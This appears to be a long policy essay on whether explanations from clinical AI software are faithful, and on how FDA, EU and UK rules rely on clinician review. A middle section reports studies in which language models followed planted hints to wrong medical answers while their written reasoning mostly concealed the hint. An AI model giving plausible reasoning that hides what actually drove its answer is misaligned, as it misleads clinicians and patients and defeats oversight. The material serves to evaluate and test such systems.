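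## Cancer software: testing whether an explanation is accurate and usable

An explanation can make medical sense and still be false. Suppose software recommends a breast cancer drug and gives as its reason that the tumour is HER2-positive, meaning that its cells carry a large amount of a protein the drug attacks. A clinician would probably accept that reason, but the software may have copied the drug's name from an old clinic letter. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually led to the model's output. Clinicians can't tell from the screen whether an explanation is faithful, so somebody has to test it. Two cancer products in the AI Airlock offer very different things to test.

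### OncoFlow: two models and three kinds of explanation

OncoFlow prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. One model extracts facts such as tumour size from pathology and radiology reports, and another matches those facts to treatments in clinical guidelines. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes tests using 12,000 anonymised reports from an NHS trust. The first model extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy, and the second retrieved the relevant NICE and European guidelines with 92% accuracy.

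The product explains itself in three ways:

- explainability statement: a written description of how the software works in general
- step-by-step reasoning: the path from the patient's results to the recommendation
- feature-importance charts: bars showing which facts influenced the output most

The statement lets a clinician check which guidelines the software uses, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. The steps are more useful because the clinician can compare each extracted fact with the original report. If a recommendation depends on five facts, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. The explanation of the matching model's output could then be accurate even though the recommendation was based on wrong facts. A chart might show that HER2 status affected the recommendation, but not that the extraction model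 had extracted it incorrectly.

At an MHRA workshop in March 2025, participants thought OncoFlow's step-by-step reasoning was a useful starting point and expected teams to review it faster as they got used to it. They worried that software working only from the health record would miss patients' preferences and social circumstances. Of the 16 clinicians the OncoFlow team surveyed, seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped clinicians catch OncoFlow's errors, so these opinions aren't evidence of safety.

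### PANProfiler: measuring the tissue on the slide

PANProfiler Colorectal checks images of bowel cancer tissue for signs of a fault in DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment. It labels each tumour stable, unstable (the fault is present) or indeterminate. According to a case study by its maker, Panakeia, published by the MHRA, the software gave a definite answer about 80% of the time in a blinded test on 791 patients. About 29% of the "unstable" answers were wrong, partly because the fault is uncommon. Pathologists therefore have good reason to want help spotting doubtful results.

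Panakeia argues that heatmaps provide poor help. Two clinicians can interpret the same heatmap differently, and the colours don't correspond to defined amounts of influence. The company instead used a separate AI classifier to sort the contents of 545 slide images into nine categories, and calculated two percentages:

- Tissue%: tissue as a share of tissue, background, debris and fat
- Tumour%: tumour as a share of all the tissue, including immune cells, mucus, muscle, normal lining and connective tissue

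If 600 of an image's 1,000 equal squares contain tissue and 120 of those contain tumour, Tissue% is 60 and Tumour% is 20. A pathologist can look at the slide and see whether 20% is about right. A laboratory could also set a minimum and order a conventional test for any slide below it.

However, these percentages are a quality check on the sample and don't explain PANProfiler's answer. They come from a different model and would be the same if PANProfiler had given the opposite answer. Panakeia compares them to the quality checks used in genetic sequencing. Such a check is useful if PANProfiler makes more mistakes on slides with little tumour. Panakeia says tumour content explains differences in reliability, but it doesn't report error rates for slides with high and low Tumour%. A regulator should ask for those rates. The company also acknowledges that mistakes by the tissue classifier could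 make the percentages wrong, and all its slides came from Leeds.

The MHRA's programme report calls this approach more structured and verifiable than a purely visual heatmap. That is fair, although a pathologist can verify the amount of tumour but not the reason for the result. According to the MHRA, participants in a February 2026 workshop wanted both numerical and descriptive explanations, and thought clinicians needed enough information to question and override the software. This account again records opinions rather than the results of a test.

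### How explanations can mislead

A heatmap leaves clinicians to work out why an area mattered, and it may also mark the wrong area. The Decoder reports on a study by Rajpurkar and colleagues at Harvard in which every heatmap method located disease less accurately than radiologists did. The heatmaps may have misrepresented which areas the model used, or the model may have used the wrong areas. Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings can't show which explanation is correct.

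SHAP, the method behind some of OncoFlow's charts, divides a model's score among the facts that produced it. It calculates how much adding each fact changes the score, then averages that change over every possible order of adding the facts. In this invented example, a model scores a drug's suitability from two facts.

| Facts available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| HER2 status only | 30 |
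| Lymph node result only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

HER2 status adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The lymph node result adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 40. The starting score of 20 plus these two values is 90.

Now suppose the clinician discovers that the HER2 result belongs to another patient. Going by the chart, the clinician would subtract 30 points and get 60, but the model's score without HER2 status is 40. Most of the effect comes from the two facts in combination, and SHAP has split that joint effect between them. OncoFlow also tried SHAP-IQ, a variant that can show joint effects.

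LIME, another method OncoFlow used, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the results, so the formula can depend on which changes LIME tries. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP and LIME identify influential features but don't show what association the model has learned. Workshop participants suggested comparing different methods' outputs with each other and with what clinicians find plausible. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, since a false explanation can also be plausible.

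The passage quoted in a source citation may be genuine but out of date, or apply to a different group of patients. OncoFlow had difficulty where guidelines overlapped or lacked clear criteria for subgroups. Retrieving sources can still reduce invention. SmartGuideline, another product in the Airlock pilot, answered 436 medical questions from NICE guidelines without inventing anything, whereas a model without retrieval invented information 23 times. However, SmartGuideline had a higher rate of omissions, which readers can't detect from a citation.

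Faithfulness also matters less for citations. If the current guideline clearly supports the treatment for this patient, it makes little difference whether the model found the passage before or after choosing the treatment.

A language model's written reasoning is harder to check because the model generates it as text, just like the answer, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. OncoFlow's developers found that asking for reasoning made possible sources of error easier to trace. That may well be true even if the reasoning is sometimes unfaithful, because a clinician can still spot a false fact in it.

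### Three tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of heatmaps. The test replaces a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones, which should change a faithful heatmap a great deal. Some methods produced heatmaps that did change, but others produced heatmaps that stayed much the same and resembled a simple tracing of the edges in the image. A method that fails this test can't be showing what the model learned, though one that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways. Because the test requires access to the weights, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory should run it, not a hospital.

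Testers can also remove whatever the explanation identifies as important. For a heatmap, they blank out the highlighted area and see whether the score falls further than when they blank out a random area of the same size. For OncoFlow, they could delete the HER2 result from the record and see whether the recommendation changes.

Afolabi and colleagues did this with written reasoning. They gave 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to support its reasoning with exact quotations from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

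That figure doesn't mean that 90% of the reasoning was false, because a patient with five signs of heart failure will still appear to have it if one of them is left out. The researchers accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compared rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 initially got only eight questions wrong, so its rate of improvement is based on those eight. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points for all three models.

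The third test inserts a hint and checks whether the hint appears in the reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a line stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
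| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

The hint was blunt, and the models may have treated it as an instruction, so they might follow a passing remark in a patient's record less often. It is more worrying that most of the explanations didn't mention the hint, because a clinician would have read a medical argument for the wrong answer with no sign of where that answer came from. Claude's openness about the hint didn't make it much more resistant, but the clinician would at least have known what to check.

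A model's failure to mention a cue matters only if the cue changed its answer. In another experiment, the researchers made B the correct answer to every example question. The models never mentioned this pattern, but it barely affected their choices.

### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 general-knowledge and science questions, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

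Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint, which appeared in about 87.5% of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A product that shows clinicians only the final answer could therefore hide most of the acknowledgements, so testers should score the text that users see. They should also keep the scoring method fixed, because the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases.

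Young summarises earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was also the most accurate extraction model in OncoFlow's tests. The 39% doesn't carry over to cancer records, but it is a good reason to run the hint test on them. In a simulated clinic letter, a tester could add a false line saying that the team had already agreed on a certain drug. If the recommendation changes to that drug, the explanation should mention the letter.

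*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any written account of a model's computation leaves things out, and the reasons it does include may be genuine. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but an incomplete account can mislead as badly as a false one. A clinician deciding whether to override the software needs to know if an error in a letter changed its output. A manufacturer should therefore report the hint test as a measure of what the explanation discloses.

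### Can an explanation justify an individual decision?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. It favors rigorous internal and external validation of models and cautions against requiring explainability. The later results on hints strengthen this case, since a model that can write a convincing argument for a planted wrong answer can probably do the same for its own mistakes. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) also warns that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

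Validation produces averages, so even if software is right for 95% of patients, the clinician still has to decide whether the patient in the room is one of the other 5%. Human review can work only if something on the screen or in the record helps with that decision. Tumour%, a quoted guideline or an extracted fact beside its source can all give the clinician something to check, even if the clinician doesn't know how the model reached its output.

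Another reply is to use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) distinguish these from black-box models with explanations added afterwards. They think such added explanations give users only a false sense of understanding. With a five-item scoring rule, for example, a clinician can redo the sum by hand, and the rule is a faithful explanation of the score because it is the model itself.

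A simple model might be safer than a black box even if it is less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a black box is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians catch 30% of its errors, while a scoring rule is wrong in 6% and they catch 60%. In 10,000 cases, clinicians would miss 350 errors with the black box and 240 with the rule, ignoring any correct outputs they wrongly override. A manufacturer would have to show that clinicians catch a larger share of the simple model's errors.

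Interpretability sometimes reduces accuracy, as OncoFlow's experience shows, although the MHRA's workshop report repeats a point from the agency's earlier work that it is a myth that it must. OncoFlow's rule-based system handled dates and numbers well but performed poorly on complex findings in varied reports, and rules also failed at matching treatments. Simple models are more realistic when the data are already structured.

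The case for using explanations is stronger in auditing, where nobody relies on a single one. An auditor could average SHAP values over 1,000 recommendations, notice that the patient's postcode has a large influence on the choice of drug, and then change the postcode in copies of the records to see whether the recommendations change. Explanations only have to suggest what to test, so an occasional unfaithful one does little harm. In the respiratory failure experiment, heatmaps that highlighted bone density did little to help clinicians, but an auditor who saw the same highlighting in hundreds of X-rays would have had good reason to investigate.

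### What to check after deployment

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, argue that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and its users rather than a property of the model, so it depends partly on whether clinicians open the explanation. Workshop participants liked summary displays that let users click for more detail, but some users will never click. If reading the explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch from 60% to 70%, but they open it for only one wrong output in five, the overall share caught rises only to 62%.

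A log of how often staff open explanations can also help hospitals interpret agreement rates. FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard from the Airlock pilot, tracks how often staff agree with the AI, and the MHRA reports that the dashboard identified a pattern of over-reliance at one of two hospital sites. Like the override rate, the agreement rate alone doesn't show who was right. But if staff usually agree with the AI and rarely open its explanations, the hospital has a stronger reason to run a planted-error test.

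A model update can change what an explanation means. When Panakeia updated PANProfiler from version 1.0 to 1.1, the share of definite results on the same validation set rose from 54% to 81%. Tumour% comes from a separate classifier, so it may not have changed. A pathologist used to seeing indeterminate results for most slides with little tumour might now get definite results for many of them, with the same Tumour% beside each. The manufacturer would need to recalculate error rates by Tumour% before laboratories could safely keep using their old cut-offs.

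For OncoFlow, the manufacturer could keep a fixed set of cases and rerun the removal and hint tests whenever it changes a language model. If the recommendations stay the same but the reasons change, the manufacturer should tell users. Guidelines also change, and workshop participants wanted the display to alert users to updates in reference information.

Participants also agreed that the reasoning must make missing data clear. The manufacturer can easily test this by deleting the HER2 result from simulated records and counting how often the explanation shows that it is missing. If it does so for all of 60 records, the failure rate is probably below 5%. In live use, the hospital can compare the gaps in a sample of real records with those shown in the explanations. Neither check covers facts that were never in the record, such as a patient's wish to avoid chemotherapy, so the display should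 include a permanent reminder to ask about them.

When a patient complains or comes to harm, investigators need the explanation that the clinician saw. The software may not reproduce it later, because a language model may give different reasons the second time, and the model or the guideline may have changed. The hospital should therefore store the explanation with the output, the input data, the model and guideline versions, and a record of whether anyone opened the explanation. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific model version.

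The stored text is good evidence of what information the clinician had, but weak evidence of why the software erred. Investigators can look for the cause by rerunning the archived version with the suspect fact removed or corrected. Clinicians should also be able to report a misleading explanation when the output was right and nobody was harmed, because the same fault could accompany a wrong output next time. They make little use of the existing reporting schemes, so a button beside the explanation would probably collect more of these cases than a separate form.

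## United States: rules that rest on the clinician's independent review

In the United States, the explanation that decision-support software gives can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, on condition that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA does not oversee software that meets the Act's conditions as a device, even if clinicians accept whatever it recommends.

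### The independent-review test

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on the exclusion. Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria, in summary:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
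3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Under the first criterion, software that analyses mammograms, colonoscopy video, skin lesions or tumour slides is a device, however well it explains its output. This covers most of the cases described so far. The explanation does affect whether products that work from records and text, such as OncoFlow, count as devices.

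For software to meet the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how its developers built and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

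The recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers usually decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The table compares the later version with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
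| A risk score | Fails criterion 3 | A score for future heart disease can get the same leniency, but a prediction for the next 24 hours cannot |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Considered mainly under criterion 4 |
| When automation bias is more likely | With a single answer, and in urgent decisions | In urgent decisions |

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the updates incremental. But the change could allow a manufacturer whose product gives one answer to sell it without FDA review. National Law Review warns that software for urgent use is still more likely to count as a device.

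In 2022 the FDA reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than to accept one from a list. In the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, however, radiologists followed wrong advice more often with a ranked list than with a single diagnosis. The FDA's decision to drop its assumption is therefore defensible, but the agency did not add a check on whether clinicians reject a single recommendation when it is wrong.

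### Two similar products on opposite sides of the line

The guidance gives two examples: software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer, and software that ranks treatments for depression. They differ mainly in what they show the clinician.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Diagnosis and demographics | Diagnosis and demographics |
| Source of the ranking | Database of clinical studies | Database of clinical studies |
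| Urgent decision | No | No |
| Full study reports | Identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available to the user |
| Studies closest to this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Drug warnings | Shown | Not shown |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

Both products meet the first three criteria. They use medical information instead of images or signals, and they offer a professional several options. The cancer product also meets the fourth, because an oncologist can find the studies behind the ranking and judge whether they apply to the patient. A psychiatrist using the other product can see which facts about the patient it used, but can't check why it ranked one treatment above another.

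Suppose, to use invented figures, that each product ranks the wrong treatment first in 500 of 10,000 cases and that clinicians catch 40% of those errors, so 300 get through with each product. The maker of the depression product could take it out of device regulation by adding the study reports, the closest matches and the warnings. If busy psychiatrists never opened the reports, 300 errors would still get through. A competing product with a sparser display would remain regulated as a device even if its users caught 90% of its errors.

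This happens because the fourth criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends and how it designs the product. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. A developer could plant errors in such a test, but in its guidance the FDA doesn't ask for a catch rate, before or after sale. It also doesn't ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful or helps clinicians spot wrong advice, which the experiments on explanations give good reason to doubt.

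According to a footnote in the 2022 guidance, the government can bring excluded software back under regulation only if it finds, after giving notice and taking comments, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Evidence for this would be hard to collect, because the duty to report injuries applies to device makers. The FDA would have to rely on researchers, hospitals or volunteers to tell it that clinicians were accepting dangerous recommendations.

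### What the FDA can see after a device goes on sale

For software that is a device, the FDA has four main sources of information:

- adverse event reports: manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if repeated
- complaint files: manufacturers must record complaints and evaluate them
- inspections: FDA investigators can visit manufacturers and examine those files and other quality records
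- surveillance studies: under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on certain devices already on sale

When a clinician accepts a wrong output, the error rarely looks like a malfunction. FDA rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a manufacturer specifies that its software detects 95% of cancers, a radiologist who trusts the software and overlooks one of the other 5% has not witnessed a malfunction, because the software performed as specified.

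The case could still qualify as a serious injury, since under the rules a device can contribute to harm through user error. But somebody has to connect the injury with the software. The signed record contains the clinician's decision, and a hospital that investigates may attribute the error to the clinician without checking what the screen displayed.

A change in clinicians' oversight might be hard to detect from the injury reports the FDA receives. In an invented example, software produces a million outputs a year, and 2% are wrong. Clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so 8,000 get through. If one in 100 of those causes serious injury and a hospital traces one injury in ten to the software, the FDA receives eight reports. If the catch rate falls to 40%, 12,000 errors get through and the FDA receives 12 reports. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four reports, and the FDA would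 not know how many outputs the software had produced.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) potentially involved the AI, and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events and classed only 7% as problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as device faults. Use problems may be more dangerous, but people may also report them mainly when a patient has been harmed, whereas a device fault is obvious even when nobody is hurt.

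According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that the reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injury or death but no details of risks specific to AI. Adding a field for "clinician accepted a wrong output" would make existing reports more useful, though it would not reveal errors that nobody noticed.

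A surveillance study could reveal them, because the manufacturer would have to look for them. An order under section 522 could require the manufacturer to re-read a random sample of outputs or run a planted-error test. But Coleman and Pencina (2025) report in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the FDA describes its authority to order such surveillance as limited and says it lacks the resources to expand it much.

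### The 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The request covers performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, triggers for closer investigation, human-AI interaction and barriers to monitoring.

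Two questions concern human-AI interaction. One is how patterns of use and users' interactions influence a device's performance over time. The other is which design features, training or communication have proved most effective at keeping use safe as systems change. Neither is about how to measure whether clinicians catch errors, although a respondent could have raised this under either. It would also have fit under another question, on balancing expert review with automated monitoring.

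AMIA (2025), the professional association for medical informatics, recommended measuring human-AI interaction alongside accuracy and clinical outcomes, but did not specify which interaction measures to use. The AHA wanted adverse event reporting to cover bias, hallucinations and model drift.

Industry groups mostly argued that the FDA already has the tools it needs. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, opposed new post-market frameworks built only for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties that apply to every device, including monitoring feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, pointed out that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

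They are right that these systems could include a way to measure oversight. If a manufacturer's risk file counts clinician review as a safeguard, the manufacturer ought to have evidence that the safeguard works, and an inspector could ask to see it. RAPS lists risk management and complaint handling among the most common subjects of FDA inspectors' observations under the quality rules that took effect in 2026. But complaints and ordinary device logs will not show whether clinician review works, because neither reveals the errors that clinicians missed. The existing framework would be adequate only if the FDA told manufacturers what it expected them to measure.

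The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, wanted oversight proportionate to risk, with mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices. It listed human involvement among the factors that reduce risk. Including this factor makes sense when a manufacturer has shown that people catch errors. But if human involvement alone is enough for lighter oversight, the FDA will do the least monitoring of the products that rely most on people to catch errors, even though no one has tested whether they do.

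### What the FDA has done since

Besides revising its decision-support guidance, the FDA has started a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, the pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. No clinician has to check each reply before the patient hears it, so a catch rate would not apply, and the data would have to show how safe the replies themselves are.

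In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the proposed risk assessment, which considers how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also asks whether risk is higher when the users are patients or generalists instead of specialists, because they may be less able to judge an output. This question ties independent review more closely to users' actual abilities. The FDA also recognises that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on.

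For monitoring after sale, the paper suggests repeating benchmark tests, watching for drift and having clinicians periodically review a sample of outputs. Benchmarks test only the software. A sample review could also measure oversight, but only if the reviewers worked blind and checked what the original clinician had done with each output.

The details matter because the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The evidence before authorisation is already thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.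 The search may have missed some studies, but not enough to change these findings much. If the FDA relaxes its requirements for authorisation and later monitoring covers only the software, a failure of clinician review could go unnoticed at both stages.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500.

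The most practical step came in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said it was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. He also questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, such as a clinician looking at an X-ray alongside the AI. The article adds that a hospital can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors, and needs to audit whether the check works. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

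The framework could therefore include a catch rate, but none of these steps yet requires a manufacturer or hospital to measure one.

### Price's case against relying on the clinician

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has long questioned the assumption that a person in the loop makes an algorithm safe. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, expecting to get the strengths of both. But people and machines working together create problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias, and people may lose the skills they need to take over.

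They propose regulating the human and the machine as one system. In their view, lawmakers should first decide what the person is there for, since correcting errors, taking responsibility and treating patients with dignity are different jobs. Lawmakers should then make sure the person has the training, time, information and authority to do that job. The fourth criterion of the Cures Act covers only part of this. It requires information for the clinician, but not proof that the clinician can use it. It also doesn't require that the clinician have time to read it, although software for urgent uses fails the criterion.

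In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), Price argues that a central regulator will struggle to ensure that software works well in every setting, especially in hospitals with few resources. He proposes evaluating and overseeing it where clinicians use it, with policy support to help those places build the capacity. Local evaluation suits the measurement of catch rates, which depend on staffing and workload as well as on the product. But the hospitals most likely to have overstretched reviewers are also the least able to audit them.

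### The Paragon Institute's case for targeted surveillance

Writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a policy research organisation, Coleman and Pencina also want more monitoring after sale, but only for devices that can give different outputs for the same input and that pose a medium or high risk of harm. All other devices would stay under the existing safety processes.

Devices that adapt to new data would periodically undergo the manufacturer's original tests again, less often if the results stayed stable. For devices whose unpredictability is built into their programming, hospitals would collect data on wrong outputs, safety events and bad outcomes from their electronic records. They would share summaries through a registry, but not individual patients' data. The system would be voluntary, and Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join partly to avoid lawsuits.

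The registry is the most useful part of the proposal for assessing oversight. If one hospital has many more bad outcomes than others with the same device, the cause may be how its staff use the software. According to the proposal, such comparisons can expose problems that aren't technical. Repeating the original tests would not expose them, because no clinician takes part in those tests.

Choosing devices by their unpredictability is harder to justify. A program that gives the same wrong answer every time is predictable, but clinicians can still accept that answer. Under this proposal, it would get no extra monitoring even if its safety depended entirely on their review. A regulator concerned with oversight would do better to select devices by how much harm would follow if clinicians stopped catching errors.

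The learned intermediary rule can protect a manufacturer from liability when it has disclosed a device's risks and the clinician decides to use it. Coleman and Pencina think the rule would not cover complex AI that clinicians can't understand well enough to assess. If courts agree, providing an explanation could help shift liability to the clinician as well as take the software out of device regulation. The manufacturer would then have two reasons to provide one, even if it didn't help clinicians catch errors.

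### The arguments against heavier duties

Opponents of heavier duties argue that they could harm patients by delaying useful products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing a device by its independence and the consequences of its errors, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. It also wants clinician oversight and practicality to be central to the rules. Coleman and Pencina add that expensive monitoring would widen the advantage of rich hospitals over poorer ones.

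The workload is a legitimate concern. Re-reading the 4,650 outputs in the earlier example would take an expert more than 230 hours, assuming three minutes each, and a small hospital could hardly spare that much time for a single product. If ten hospitals shared the work, each would need about 23 hours, but the pooled result could hide poor oversight at one of them.

The objection that a requirement would delay access applies less strongly to measuring oversight than to demanding more trials before sale, because patients would already have access to the product. The FDA could also limit the duty to devices whose manufacturers count clinician review as a safeguard against serious harm. A manufacturer that found the measurement too expensive could instead show that its software was safe without the review.

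## European Union and United Kingdom: duties to keep oversight effective

In the United States, a product's legal status can depend on whether clinicians could review the basis for its output. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, and it mentions automation bias. But these rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and they don't specify how to measure effectiveness. The UK has no equivalent law and relies on general surveillance rules for medical devices, which the government has promised to adapt for AI.

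### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Under EU device rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this certification. The Act's definition of AI, in the 2024 text that SpringLex reproduces, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both image classifiers and language models.

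Under Article 13, manufacturers must give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the software's accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. They don't have to state how well clinicians judge the output. For example, a hospital could learn that the software is wrong in 2% of cases without learning that clinicians in the manufacturer's tests caught only 40% of those errors.

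Article 14, the main provision on oversight, requires a design that enables the people overseeing the software to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret or override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the software too much. Awareness is weak protection, since wrong advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their AI training.

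On a narrow reading of this article, a manufacturer complies by providing a warning, an explanation and an override button. On a broader one, oversight is effective only if people catch errors. The list of abilities supports the narrow reading, but under the article, oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risks, and an override button doesn't reduce risk if nobody uses it. I think the broader reading is closer to the article's purpose, although it would be unfair to blame a manufacturer for a hospital's staffing. Comparing hospitals would help to separate the effects of the design from those of working conditions. If the share of errors caught drops from 60% to 40% at ten hospitals after a redesign of the screen, the design is the likely cause. If it drops at only one of them, that hospital should look first at its own working conditions.

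Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Support could include enough time to check each output, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

Six months is a short period for an audit. If a cancer appears 18 months after a clear mammogram, the hospital may already have deleted the log of what the software showed the radiologist. An auditor who needs to re-read 4,650 outputs, as in the earlier example, would find enough in six months of logs only if the hospital's software produced at least 775 a month. The log may also omit what the clinician did with the output. The Act expressly requires logs to identify who verified a result only for certain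 biometric systems.

Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Most diagnostic devices fall outside it, so a woman whose mammogram received a misleadingly low score would probably have no right to an explanation under it. Where the right applies, the explanation comes after the decision, so it can't help the clinician catch an error at the time, though a patient's request might reveal one later.

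Finally, Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, so a manufacturer would have to keep checking that people can oversee the software effectively. This is the strongest basis in the Act for asking for a catch rate after sale. However, under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data but are not required to, so a manufacturer could have a duty to evaluate oversight without a right to the hospital records it would need.

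### When the duties reach medical devices

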